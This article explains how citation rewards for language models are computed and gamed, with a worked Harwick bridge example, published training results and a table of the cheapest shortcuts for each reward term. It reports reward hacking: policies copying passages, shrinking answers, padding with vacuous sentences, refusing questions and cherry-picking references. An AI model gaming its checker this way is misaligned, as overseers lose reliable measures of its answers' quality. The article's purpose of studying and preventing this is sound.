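# How language models game citation rewards, and what prevents it

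## Cited answers, automatic checkers and reward gaming

In a cited answer, a language model attaches to each statement a pointer to the text that supports it. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches a few passages and the model reads them with the question, then writes an answer with citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined a version of the task that much later work reuses. Its benchmark, ALCE, supplies 100-word passages, treats each sentence of the answer as one statement and allows citations to up to three passages per statement.

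Citations help a reader only if the sources support what the answer says. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people audit four commercial search assistants. The cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Developers have since tried to fix this with a citation reward, a training score that depends on the citations in an answer or on how well sources support its statements. An automatic checker makes the judgements used to calculate the score. These judgements only approximate what a reader wants, so a model can learn to raise the score without writing better answers.

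### Supported, true and useful

A source supports a statement when it gives enough evidence for it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests this by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album to November 1968. The passage supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, because the reader can calculate his age from the two dates. The test deliberately does not assess whether the source is correct.

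An answer can therefore be supported by its source and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind, answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. Human raters marked the answer as supported. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) also tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

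An answer can be supported by its citation and still be unhelpful. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds on the outside. The quoted page did say so, and raters accepted the support, but they rejected the sentence as a reply to the question. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, people found responses less helpful as citation precision increased (a correlation of −0.96).

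### Two kinds of checker

One kind of checker is an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For citations, the premise is the cited passage and the hypothesis is the language model's sentence. *TRUE* (2022) compared twelve automatic methods on eleven datasets with human labels and found large entailment models among the strongest. An entailment model outputs a number, which a threshold converts into a verdict of supported or unsupported.

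The other kind of checker is a general language model that is given instructions, a statement and a passage, and asked to grade how well the passage supports the statement. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o this way to grade answers from 45 systems as having full, partial or no support. GPT-4o's grade matched the human judge's in 56% of cases when the human hadn't seen it, and in 72% when the human saw it first, though some of the rise may come from its influence on the human.

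A checker used in training must be inexpensive to run, because the model writes a great many answers and each contains several claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that checking one biography of 110 to 150 words, fact by fact against five documents, takes 130 to 205 separate calls. The paper's own checker, which has 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

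The checker's verdicts are used to compute two scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited sources support. A statement with no citation counts as unsupported, so recall penalises an answer that cites too little. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that help support the statement they are attached to, and it penalises citing too much. Gao and colleagues count a citation as irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement on its own and the remaining citations support the statement without it. An irrelevant citation adds nothing to the precision score, and neither does a citation attached to an unsupported statement.

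Neither score measures what an answer leaves out. Omissions are measured by coverage, which is the share of the information needed for a good answer that the answer includes.

### A worked example

An example question about the invented town of Harwick is "Why did engineers close the Harwick bridge, when will it reopen, and how can people cross until then?" The search step returns three passages.

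- **Passage A:** "Engineers closed the Harwick bridge in March 2026 after an inspection found cracks in two steel supports."
- **Passage B:** "Repairs will cost £4 million, and the council plans to reopen the bridge in autumn 2027."
- **Passage C:** "A passenger ferry crosses the river at Harwick every half hour until 9 pm."

A model writes four sentences, with its citations in round brackets.

| Sentence of the answer | Supported? | Citations that help | Kind of sentence |
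|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge at Harwick has closed (A). | Yes | 1 of 1 | Authored, vacuous |
| Engineers closed the Harwick bridge in March 2026 after an inspection found cracks in two steel supports (A). | Yes | 1 of 1 | Copied |
| Years of heavy lorry traffic caused the cracks (A). | No | 0 of 1 | Authored |
| The council aims to have the crossing back in use in the autumn of 2027, after £4 million of repairs (B, C). | Yes | 1 of 2 | Authored |

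Three of the four sentences have support, so citation recall is 75%. Three of the five citations help, so citation precision is 60%; the ferry passage does not support the sentence about repairs. A good answer needs to mention the cracks, the date and the ferry. This one mentions only the first two, so coverage is two thirds.

The last column follows *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026). A copied sentence consists mostly of word-for-word matches with the passages, and any other sentence is authored. A vacuous sentence is one the checker would accept from the question alone, such as a statement that the bridge closed when the question asks why engineers closed it. The copy share is the fraction of an answer's words that lie in verbatim matches, here 17 of 51, or one third. Only the sentence about the repairs shows that the model can restate a source faithfully in its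 own words.

The scores also depend on the grading scale. The passage mentions cracks, so a judge using three grades might give the lorry sentence partial support. Thakur and colleagues count partial support as half, which would make recall 87.5%. Whether a sentence is supported also doesn't settle whether it is true. Lorries may well have caused the cracks, but the answer cites nothing that would let a reader find out. The reopening date has full support but will be false if the work overruns.

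### Training by reward

The language model being trained is called the policy. All the methods below need a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and a citation reward can provide it.

Rejection sampling, or best-of-N, is the simplest way to use a reward. The policy writes several answers to a question, and the highest-scoring one is shown to the user or used as a training example. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained on answers selected for a combination of citation recall, citation precision and correctness. Drawing more samples raises the winning score, but *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that it also raises the risk that the reward overrates the winner.

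Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. People can choose the preferred answer, or the checker can pick the one with the larger share of supported sentences.

Reinforcement learning has the policy write fresh answers throughout training and adjusts it according to their rewards. The common method at present is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to the Harwick question have recalls of 50%, 75%, 75% and 100%. The average is 75% and the standard deviation about 17.7 points, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the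 100% answer more probable and the 50% answer less so. The answer in the table, at 75%, has no influence, while an answer consisting only of the copied sentence would get the +1.41 advantage. Every word in an answer receives the same advantage, so a weak sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more probable along with the rest.

Most reinforcement learning of this kind adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows as the policy's next-word probabilities move away from those of the model it started from, whether or not the change improves the answers. A coefficient sets its strength. Some methods subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Menick and colleagues used a KL penalty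 in training GopherCite to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

### What counts as gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which training uses in its place. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

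Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. If the reward covers only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1, while a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0 despite cleaning twice as many. They also proved that when every possible randomized policy is available, a proxy can be safe from this only if it or the true reward is constant. The proof shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but experiments are needed to learn whether training finds such a change.

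The Harwick answer contains such a trade-off. An honest editor would delete the sentence about lorries, which raises recall to 100% and precision to 75% and leaves coverage at two thirds. Also deleting the sentence about the repairs raises precision to 100%, but it cuts coverage to one third because the answer loses the reopening date. A reward built from recall and precision gives the second edit a higher score, even though a reader waiting for the bridge to reopen would prefer the first.

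Gaming here means any behaviour that raises the reward while the quality the reward stands for stays the same or falls. This is slightly wider than the formal definition because it includes cases where quality stays the same. Other writers use the terms reward hacking, specification gaming or over-optimization. The general principle is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), higher scores typically go with better answers early in training, until stronger optimization leads the policy to kinds of output that the evaluator scores unreliably.

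### How attribution became a training target

Citations entered language-model training to make human grading easier. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser and collected quotations. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) required these references so that graders could judge an answer's accuracy without doing their own research. The team gathered about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one its reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

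GopherCite, which followed in March 2022, had to quote its evidence word for word, and a constraint on its output guaranteed that the quotation appeared in the source. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, which made support an explicit part of the training signal. Its best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

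Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that graders will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to worsen with more capable models. Menick and colleagues gave a similar example, in which an answer cites a study but omits several failed attempts to replicate it. GopherCite's reward model could not have detected the omission, because the only evidence it received was the quotation the system had selected. Both papers proposed debate as a partial remedy, in which a second model searches for evidence against the claim.

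In these two systems, the reward still came from a model of human preferences. In 2023, ALCE replaced the human grader of citations with an entailment model for evaluation, and a year later Huang and colleagues used its scores as rewards. An entailment model's input contains only the cited passages and the sentence, so, like GopherCite's reward model, it can't account for the failed replications.

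## How a citation reward is computed

After the policy finishes an answer, a program splits it into statements, looks up the passages each statement cites, and sends each statement with its passages to the checker. The program combines the checker's verdicts into scores and assigns the scores to words of the answer. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make highly scored words more probable.

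Two designs, called the summed reward and the averaged reward below, differ at almost all of these steps. For the summed reward, Huang and colleagues had an entailment model check each sentence and each citation, and added up the results. For the averaged reward, *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade a long research report claim by claim, and averaged the grades.

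### From an answer to verdicts

The summed reward follows ALCE and treats each sentence as one statement. The answers in one training dataset are lists, so the program joins each list item to the question to form a statement the checker can assess.

DR Tulu's policy marks its own statements by wrapping the words that a source supports in a tag carrying the source's identifier. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts this reward for another model and states the rule explicitly, counting text inside a tag as a cited claim and any other text as an uncited one.

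How an answer is split affects its score. In the Harwick answer, three of four sentences (75%) have support. If the copied sentence about the cracks were tagged as three claims (the closure in March 2026, the inspection and the cracks), five of six claims (83%) would have support, even though the wording would be the same. Zhu and colleagues partly guard against this by giving less credit when tags enclose fragments of fewer than four words or 18 characters.

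Matching citations to passages is a simple lookup. Huang and colleagues gave the policy five numbered passages per question. DR Tulu runs its own searches, and the program stores every returned snippet under its identifier, so a citation is invented if its identifier was never stored.

If a statement has several citations, both designs join the cited passages into one text, and the checker tests whether that text supports the statement. One passage can then support the first half of the statement and another the second half.

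### The summed reward

Huang and colleagues used three rewards, each of which adds or subtracts 0.2.

- **Correctness** adds 0.2 for each key piece of information in the answer and subtracts 0.2 for each missing piece.
- **Citation recall** adds 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support and subtracts 0.2 for each other sentence.
- **Citation precision** adds 0.2 for each citation that helps and subtracts 0.2 for each citation that doesn't.

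The key pieces come from the training datasets. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, they are short phrases that must appear exactly in the answer. For ELI5, which consists mostly of why and how questions, they are three claims that a language model extracted from a reference answer, and the entailment model checks whether the policy's answer contains them. The Harwick answer gives the reopening date as "the autumn of 2027", which entailment would accept but an exact search for "autumn 2027" would miss. The examples below use entailment.

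The precision test applies ALCE's rule for irrelevant citations. The checker tests whether all the cited passages together support the sentence, then whether each passage does so alone. If a passage doesn't, the checker tests the remaining passages together. A citation loses 0.2 if the full set of passages doesn't support the sentence, or if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone but the remaining passages do. Every other citation earns 0.2.

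For the Harwick sentence about the repairs, passage B is sufficient alone and the ferry passage, C, adds nothing, so B earns 0.2 and C loses 0.2. The sentence "The bridge closed in March 2026 and should reopen in autumn 2027 (A, B)" needs both passages because neither supports all of it alone, so both citations earn credit.

Removing one citation at a time can mislead when passages overlap. If two passages contain the same fact, each is sufficient alone, so both citations earn 0.2, although a reader needs only one. The opposite error can occur when a sentence needs passage A plus either of two interchangeable passages. If the sentence cites all three, it is still supported after either interchangeable passage is removed, so both of those citations lose 0.2 even though the sentence needs one of them.

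The program assigns each score to one token, a word fragment a language model writes. Each citation's score goes on its closing bracket, each sentence's recall score on the last token of the sentence, and the correctness score on the token that ends the answer. The Harwick answer scores as follows.

| Part of the answer | Citation brackets | End of sentence or answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge has closed (A) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
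| Inspection found cracks (A) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Lorries caused the cracks (A) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Reopening after repairs (B, C) | +0.2, −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| End of answer: two key pieces present, one missing | | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| **Whole answer** | | | **+0.8** |

The vacuous first sentence gets twice the citation reward of the faithful paraphrase in the fourth, because the paraphrase has a stray citation. The correctness reward narrows the gap, since omitting the reopening date would lower the answer's reward by another 0.4.

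### From token scores to weights

Every token also has a KL penalty of 0.3 times the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. If training has doubled a token's probability, the penalty is about 0.21, slightly more than the reward for a good citation. The policy can therefore make large changes only where they repeatedly bring reward.

The weight update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a second network, the value model, alongside the policy. At each token, the value model predicts how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage measures how far the later rewards exceed or fall short of these predictions, with nearby differences counting most. Under the settings Huang and colleagues chose, a difference ten tokens later has about 60% of the weight of an immediate one, and a difference fifty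 tokens later has about 8%. The penalty for the lorry sentence therefore mainly lowers the advantages of the tokens in that sentence, whereas under GRPO's usual rule it would lower the advantage of every token in the answer equally.

Huang and colleagues compared this arrangement with a holistic reward, which puts the whole sum on the answer's last token. On ASQA, reinforcement learning achieved a citation precision of 72.4% with separate scores and 70.1% with the holistic reward. Citation recall differed by only half a percentage point.

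### What the summed reward achieved

The policy was LLaMA-2-7B. It first learned the citation format by imitating answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Huang and colleagues then trained it on about 3,000 questions, using rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning. At each step of rejection sampling, the policy wrote two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers, and the program kept the eight extended answers with the highest summed reward. This continued until the answers were complete.

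| Model | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 74.7 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B after imitation | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| With reinforcement learning only | 76.3 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| With rejection sampling only | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| With both | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

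Rejection sampling alone produced most of the gain on both datasets. The entailment model that selected its training examples also computed the scores in the table, so some of that gain may reflect errors specific to that entailment model. The reinforcement learning stage used a smaller entailment model to save time, so the third row is a somewhat more independent test. This stage added smaller gains, which on ELI5 were mostly in precision.

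Correctness changed less consistently. On ASQA, the share of key phrases that appeared in the answers rose from 35.6% to 40.1%. On ELI5, the share of key claims fell from 12.0% to 11.5%, while both citation scores rose by more than ten points. When Huang and colleagues left out the correctness reward, citation scores on both datasets rose further and correctness fell.

They also tested the policy on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that it had not trained on. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, while the total number of sentences fell from 7,293 to 6,256. The policy wrote roughly 400 more supported sentences and 1,400 fewer unsupported ones, so the share rose mainly because it wrote less unsupported text. Better support made the answers easier to check, but an automatic measure of their factual accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%.

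In 30 answers from the final model, 63% of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages and 32% were redundant citations. Huang and colleagues also noticed that the answers had become more extractive, meaning closer to the passages' wording.

### The averaged reward

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model for deep research, which means it searches several times, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. Shao and colleagues built it from Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge during training.

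For each cited claim, the judge scores recall and precision. Recall is 1 if the joined snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they don't support it. Precision is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't.

An uncited claim gets a recall of 0 if the judge decides that it needs a citation, and 1 otherwise. Its precision is 1 either way. The policy therefore doesn't have to cite its introductions and transitions, which the summed reward would count as unsupported sentences.

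The program combines the two numbers into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

If precision and recall are both 0, F1 is 0. A claim that relevant snippets fully support scores 1. If they support it only partially, it scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, which is higher than the 0.5 the judge gives for partial support.

The last ingredient is a format term, the share of distinct cited identifiers that exist in the store. It is 0 if the report cites nothing. The complete formula is

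citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that exist

In the Harwick answer, three claims have full support. If the judge finds no support for the lorry claim, the average F1 is 0.75. All three cited passages exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4, or 0.85. If the judge gives the lorry claim partial support, the average rises to 0.92 and the reward to 0.95.

The irrelevant citation of the ferry passage does not lower the reward here, because the judge is given passages B and C as one text, and that text is relevant to the repairs. No step tests the citations by removing them one at a time, so any number of useless citations can be added to a useful one without penalty. The format term gives 0.4 even to a report whose claims all lack support, as long as the identifiers it cites are real.

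The wording of the judge's instructions matters as much as the formula. In the version Zhu and colleagues printed, full support means that most of the statement's information comes from the snippet, and the definition adds that "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical". A judge that follows this literally would score a copied sentence higher than an accurate paraphrase. Partial support covers statements that are more than half supported, even if a small part contradicts the snippet, so a sentence containing a plain error can receive two thirds of the credit.

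### How the averaged reward enters training

The citation reward is one part of DR Tulu's training signal. The main part scores each report against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for that question, and Shao and colleagues revise these rubrics during training. A search reward gives credit for up to three searches. A format reward, separate from the format term in the citation reward, gives 0.5 for a marked final answer, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one search.

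Zhu and colleagues publish their reward weights: 0.5 for rubrics, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citations and 0.1 for searching. With those weights, deleting the lorry sentence would raise the citation reward by 0.15 but the total reward by only 0.03.

DR Tulu trains with GRPO on groups of eight reports per question. Each report's advantage also applies to the reasoning and search queries that led to it, but training ignores the text the search tools returned. The KL coefficient is 0.001, and Zhu and colleagues set theirs to zero. These figures are hard to compare with the 0.3 in the summed design because the rewards are on different scales, but these two later policies are much freer to drift from their starting models.

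Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on questions about scientific literature, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Citation precision rose from 65.3% before reinforcement learning to 90.5% after it, and citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. Because the judges differed, a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini alone is unlikely to explain gains this large. But both judges are language models and may share some errors.

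How much of this the citation reward achieved is uncertain, because it was active for less than a third of training. Each training step produces 256 reports, and the finished model averages about 36 citations per report on the literature questions. At two judge calls per citation, one step would take around 18,000 calls. Because judging takes so many calls, Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 steps, when the reward had stopped improving. An earlier version of the model, trained for 1,900 steps with the last 1,250 lacking the citation reward, still scored 88.6% for precision and 73.7% for recall.

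The team also trained the model from step 650 to step 1,300 twice, once with the citation reward and once without it. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. These are overall scores, mostly for content, so they can hide changes in citation quality. In the main run, citation performance later declined, and the team switched the reward back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000. This suggests that the policy keeps its citation habits for a long time without direct reward but eventually loses some of them. There was no parallel run with the reward on throughout to confirm this.

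### The same edits under both rewards

Changing the Harwick answer shows what each formula encourages. The averaged scores assume that the judge finds no support for the lorry claim.

| Version of the answer | Summed reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original four sentences | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Lorry sentence deleted | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Lorry and repairs sentences deleted | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Only "The bridge at Harwick has closed (A)" | −0.2 | 1.0 |
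| Lorry sentence deleted, ferry sentence added (C) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lorry sentence deleted, three more vacuous sentences added (A) | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Deleting the unsupported claim raises both rewards. The averaged reward is then at its maximum, and it is the same for a complete answer as for one empty sentence. If all eight answers in a GRPO group score 1.0, the citation reward adds the same amount to each, and subtracting the group's average cancels it. Only the rubrics can then reward useful content.

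The summed reward penalises the one-sentence answer, and mentioning the ferry adds 0.8: 0.4 for a supported sentence with a good citation and 0.4 for supplying the missing information. But every supported sentence adds 0.4 even if it gives no useful information, so three empty sentences add 1.2, more than the ferry does. Huang and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens, which restricts such padding. Their policy wrote fewer sentences on ExpertQA after training, so those results show no sign that training led to padding.

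### The cheapest way to raise each term

The following shortcuts follow from the reward formulas alone. Whether a policy learns them depends on its initial behavior, the other rewards and how long it is trained.

| Term | Design | Cheapest way to raise it without better grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Support for each statement | Both | Copy a sentence from a passage and cite that passage |
| Sum over sentences | Summed | Add sentences that restate the question, each with a citation |
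| Average over claims | Averaged | Leave out every claim that is difficult to support |
| Need for a citation | Averaged | Add uncited transitions and summaries, each of which scores 1 |
| Helpfulness of each citation | Summed | Cite every passage that repeats the same fact |
| Relevance of the joined snippets | Averaged | Include one relevant snippet and add any others |
| Share of identifiers that exist | Averaged | Cite any snippet that the search returned, whatever it contains |
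| At least one citation | Averaged, in the separate format reward | Put a single citation anywhere in the report |
| Partial support | Averaged | Attach an unsupported detail to a sentence that is mostly supported |
| Key phrases, matched exactly | Summed, for ASQA and list questions | List many possible answers |

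## Copying the source text

Copying is the easiest way to earn credit for support under both the summed and the averaged reward, because a copied sentence is almost certain to be supported by the passage. A paraphrase is riskier because it can change the meaning. According to the Harwick passage, for example, the council plans to reopen the bridge in autumn 2027. A model that writes "The bridge will reopen in autumn 2027" presents the plan as a certainty, and a strict checker may reject the sentence.

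### How much copying pays

Pham and colleagues measured the difference in four open models before training any of them on a reward. Each model wrote eight answers to every question in four datasets. A program classed a sentence as copied if at least half its words were in runs of five or more consecutive words that also appeared in the passages. The checker rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and dataset. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, it rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones.

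A checker biased towards matching wording could have produced this result, so the team also used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported words. Among its 131,087 sentences, 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copied text to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

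A copied sentence can pass the test and still contain errors because only half the words have to match. "Engineers closed the Harwick bridge in March 2026 after a lorry hit it" shares nine of its thirteen words with passage A but gives the wrong cause.

The copied and authored sentences had different content, which limits the comparison. Models may copy simple facts and use their own words when they have to combine passages, which is harder. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of the material, but copied sentences earn more reward whatever the cause.

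A short derivation shows how much it pays. The reward R is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. If the answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a authored, and the checker supports a share s_c of the copied ones and s_a of the authored ones, then

R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) ÷ n

Writing ρ for the copied share of sentences, n_c ÷ n, makes the authored share 1 − ρ, so

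R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

For fixed support rates, the reward is linear in ρ, and it increases with ρ whenever copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones. In the human labels, s_a = 0.878 and s_c = 0.981, a gap of 0.103.

- If 20% of sentences are copied, R = 0.878 + 0.2 × 0.103, or about 0.90.
- If 80% are copied, R = 0.878 + 0.8 × 0.103, or about 0.96.

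The share of unsupported sentences drops from about 10% to 4%, although the sentences the model writes itself are exactly as unreliable as before.

Copying raises the average reward over many answers because some paraphrases fail the check and very few copies do. In the Harwick answer, however, replacing the faithful sentence about the repairs with a copy of passage B would leave the reward at 75%, because both versions have support.

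Because of the same gap, copying raises the rewards described earlier. Under the summed reward, a sentence with one citation earns 0.4 if it is supported and loses 0.4 if it isn't, so copying it adds 0.8 × 0.103, or about 0.08, to its expected reward. Under the averaged reward, raising the copied share from 20% to 80% would add about 0.04, assuming the judge never rates a sentence as partially supported.

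Selecting answers by reward favours copying even without training. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-reward answer from each set of eight, the copy share rose for every model and dataset. Rejection sampling selects answers in a similar way, which may help explain why Huang and colleagues found that their policy's answers had moved closer to the passages' wording.

The preference extends to text that the five-word test misses. The team took authored sentences that contained information beyond the question and split them into three equal groups by similarity to the nearest passage sentence. The reward's checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar group and 91.4% of the most similar. A second checker, which the team never used in training, accepted 73.3% and 89.2%. A policy can therefore raise its reward by staying close to the source without copying it.

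### What training on the reward did

To see whether a policy would exploit this, Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions with GRPO, using R as the only reward and no KL penalty. The prompt asked for a complete answer in the model's own words, without citation markers, so the checker compared each sentence with all the passages. They then repeated the training with two penalties and with DPO. The table gives the results on ASQA, where exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the text. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

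| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Answers with no authored sentence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 15.4 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 81.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 19.5 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 37.2 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 24.7 | 43.8 |

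Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum. The copy share nearly doubled, and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Four in five answers no longer contained any sentences of the model's own, despite the instruction in the prompt. Answers became shorter within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the halfway point.

Exact match fell from 45.5% to 27.6%, so the answers got worse, but probably mainly because they were too short rather than because they were copied. ASQA questions usually have several correct answers, which rarely fit into 14 words. A long answer made entirely of well-chosen quotations might have contained them all. Copying and short answers occur together because one copied sentence can get full marks under an averaged reward.

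A held-out checker judged 96.1% of the few remaining authored sentences to be supported, up from 82.5%. This increase is only weak evidence that the policy had learned to paraphrase more accurately, because it may have stopped writing the sentences that were likely to fail the check.

Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B instead learned to write empty sentences that the checker accepted, so its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. Each row for a trained model comes from a single run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

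### Penalties and preference pairs

The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, kept Qwen's copy share almost unchanged. The reward still rose by five points, but answers became shorter and the model declined to answer 14.7% of questions, up from 6.1%. The penalty worked less well on the Llama models. Averaged over five datasets, Llama-3.2-3B's copy share rose from 40.3% to 49.4% with the penalty.

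A standard result explains why the penalty can't single out copying. If training could fully optimize a reward R with a KL penalty of strength β, the probability of each answer y would be

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β)

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model. With β at 0.04, an answer that scores 1.0 gains a factor of exp(0.25 ÷ 0.04), or about 518, over an answer that scores 0.75. A fully supported paraphrase gets the same boost as a fully supported copy. Copying still gains ground, because a larger proportion of copied answers reach the full score. A larger β shrinks the boost for good and bad answers alike.

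Pham and colleagues conclude from this formula that no choice of β would remove the shortcuts. The formula is only a guide to what GRPO does in practice, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and one pass through the training questions ends well before the policy reaches the optimum. It does show that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change which behaviours the reward favours.

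The copy penalty targets the behaviour directly by subtracting λ times the copy share from the reward. The team set λ to the support gap in each model's own samples, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B. If the copy share of words is treated as equal to ρ, the derivation above gives

R − λρ = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a − λ) = s_a

so copying should bring no gain on average. The penalty did cut copying to 11.8%, but exact match fell to 20.2%, the lowest in the table. The reward still paid for anything the checker accepted, and the policy turned to refusals, declining 64.5% of questions. The penalty also has a cost for honest writing. It counts every run of five matching words, including the official names and technical phrases that a faithful paraphrase has to repeat.

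DPO on pairs of the starting model's own answers, ranked by reward, raised the copy share to 53.4%. To test whether this was because the preferred answers contained more copying, the team built a second set of pairs in which the two answers' copy shares differed by at most two percentage points and their lengths by at most one sentence. The copy share still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%. The similarity results suggest that this happened because, even when two answers copy equally, the better-supported one probably stays closer to the passages in its remaining sentences, and the policy learns to do the same.

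All five trained versions had a higher reward and a lower exact match score than the starting model. To fix this, Pham and colleagues propose giving copied sentences no credit, instead of adding a penalty for copied words.

### Copying with human graders

Copying appeared in language-model training well before anyone used an automatic checker for citations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Human labellers chose the best of four summaries, and a reward model learned to predict about 60,000 of these choices. The researchers then trained the GPT-2 model on the reward model's scores, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

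The trained models copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit posts. The team called them "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. The news model started its summary with the article's first three words in 77.6% of cases, but in only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The untrained model also skipped these openings, so the trained model may not have learned to do this from the reward.

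Copying made the summaries much more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

| Model | Whole sentences copied, news | Accurate, news | Whole sentences copied, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human preferences | 98% | 29 of 30 | 71% | 26 of 30 |
| Trained on written summaries, then on preferences | 30% | 20 of 30 | 6% | 11 of 30 |

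Without any of this training, GPT-2 was accurate in only 6 of 30 cases on each dataset. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed their meaning.

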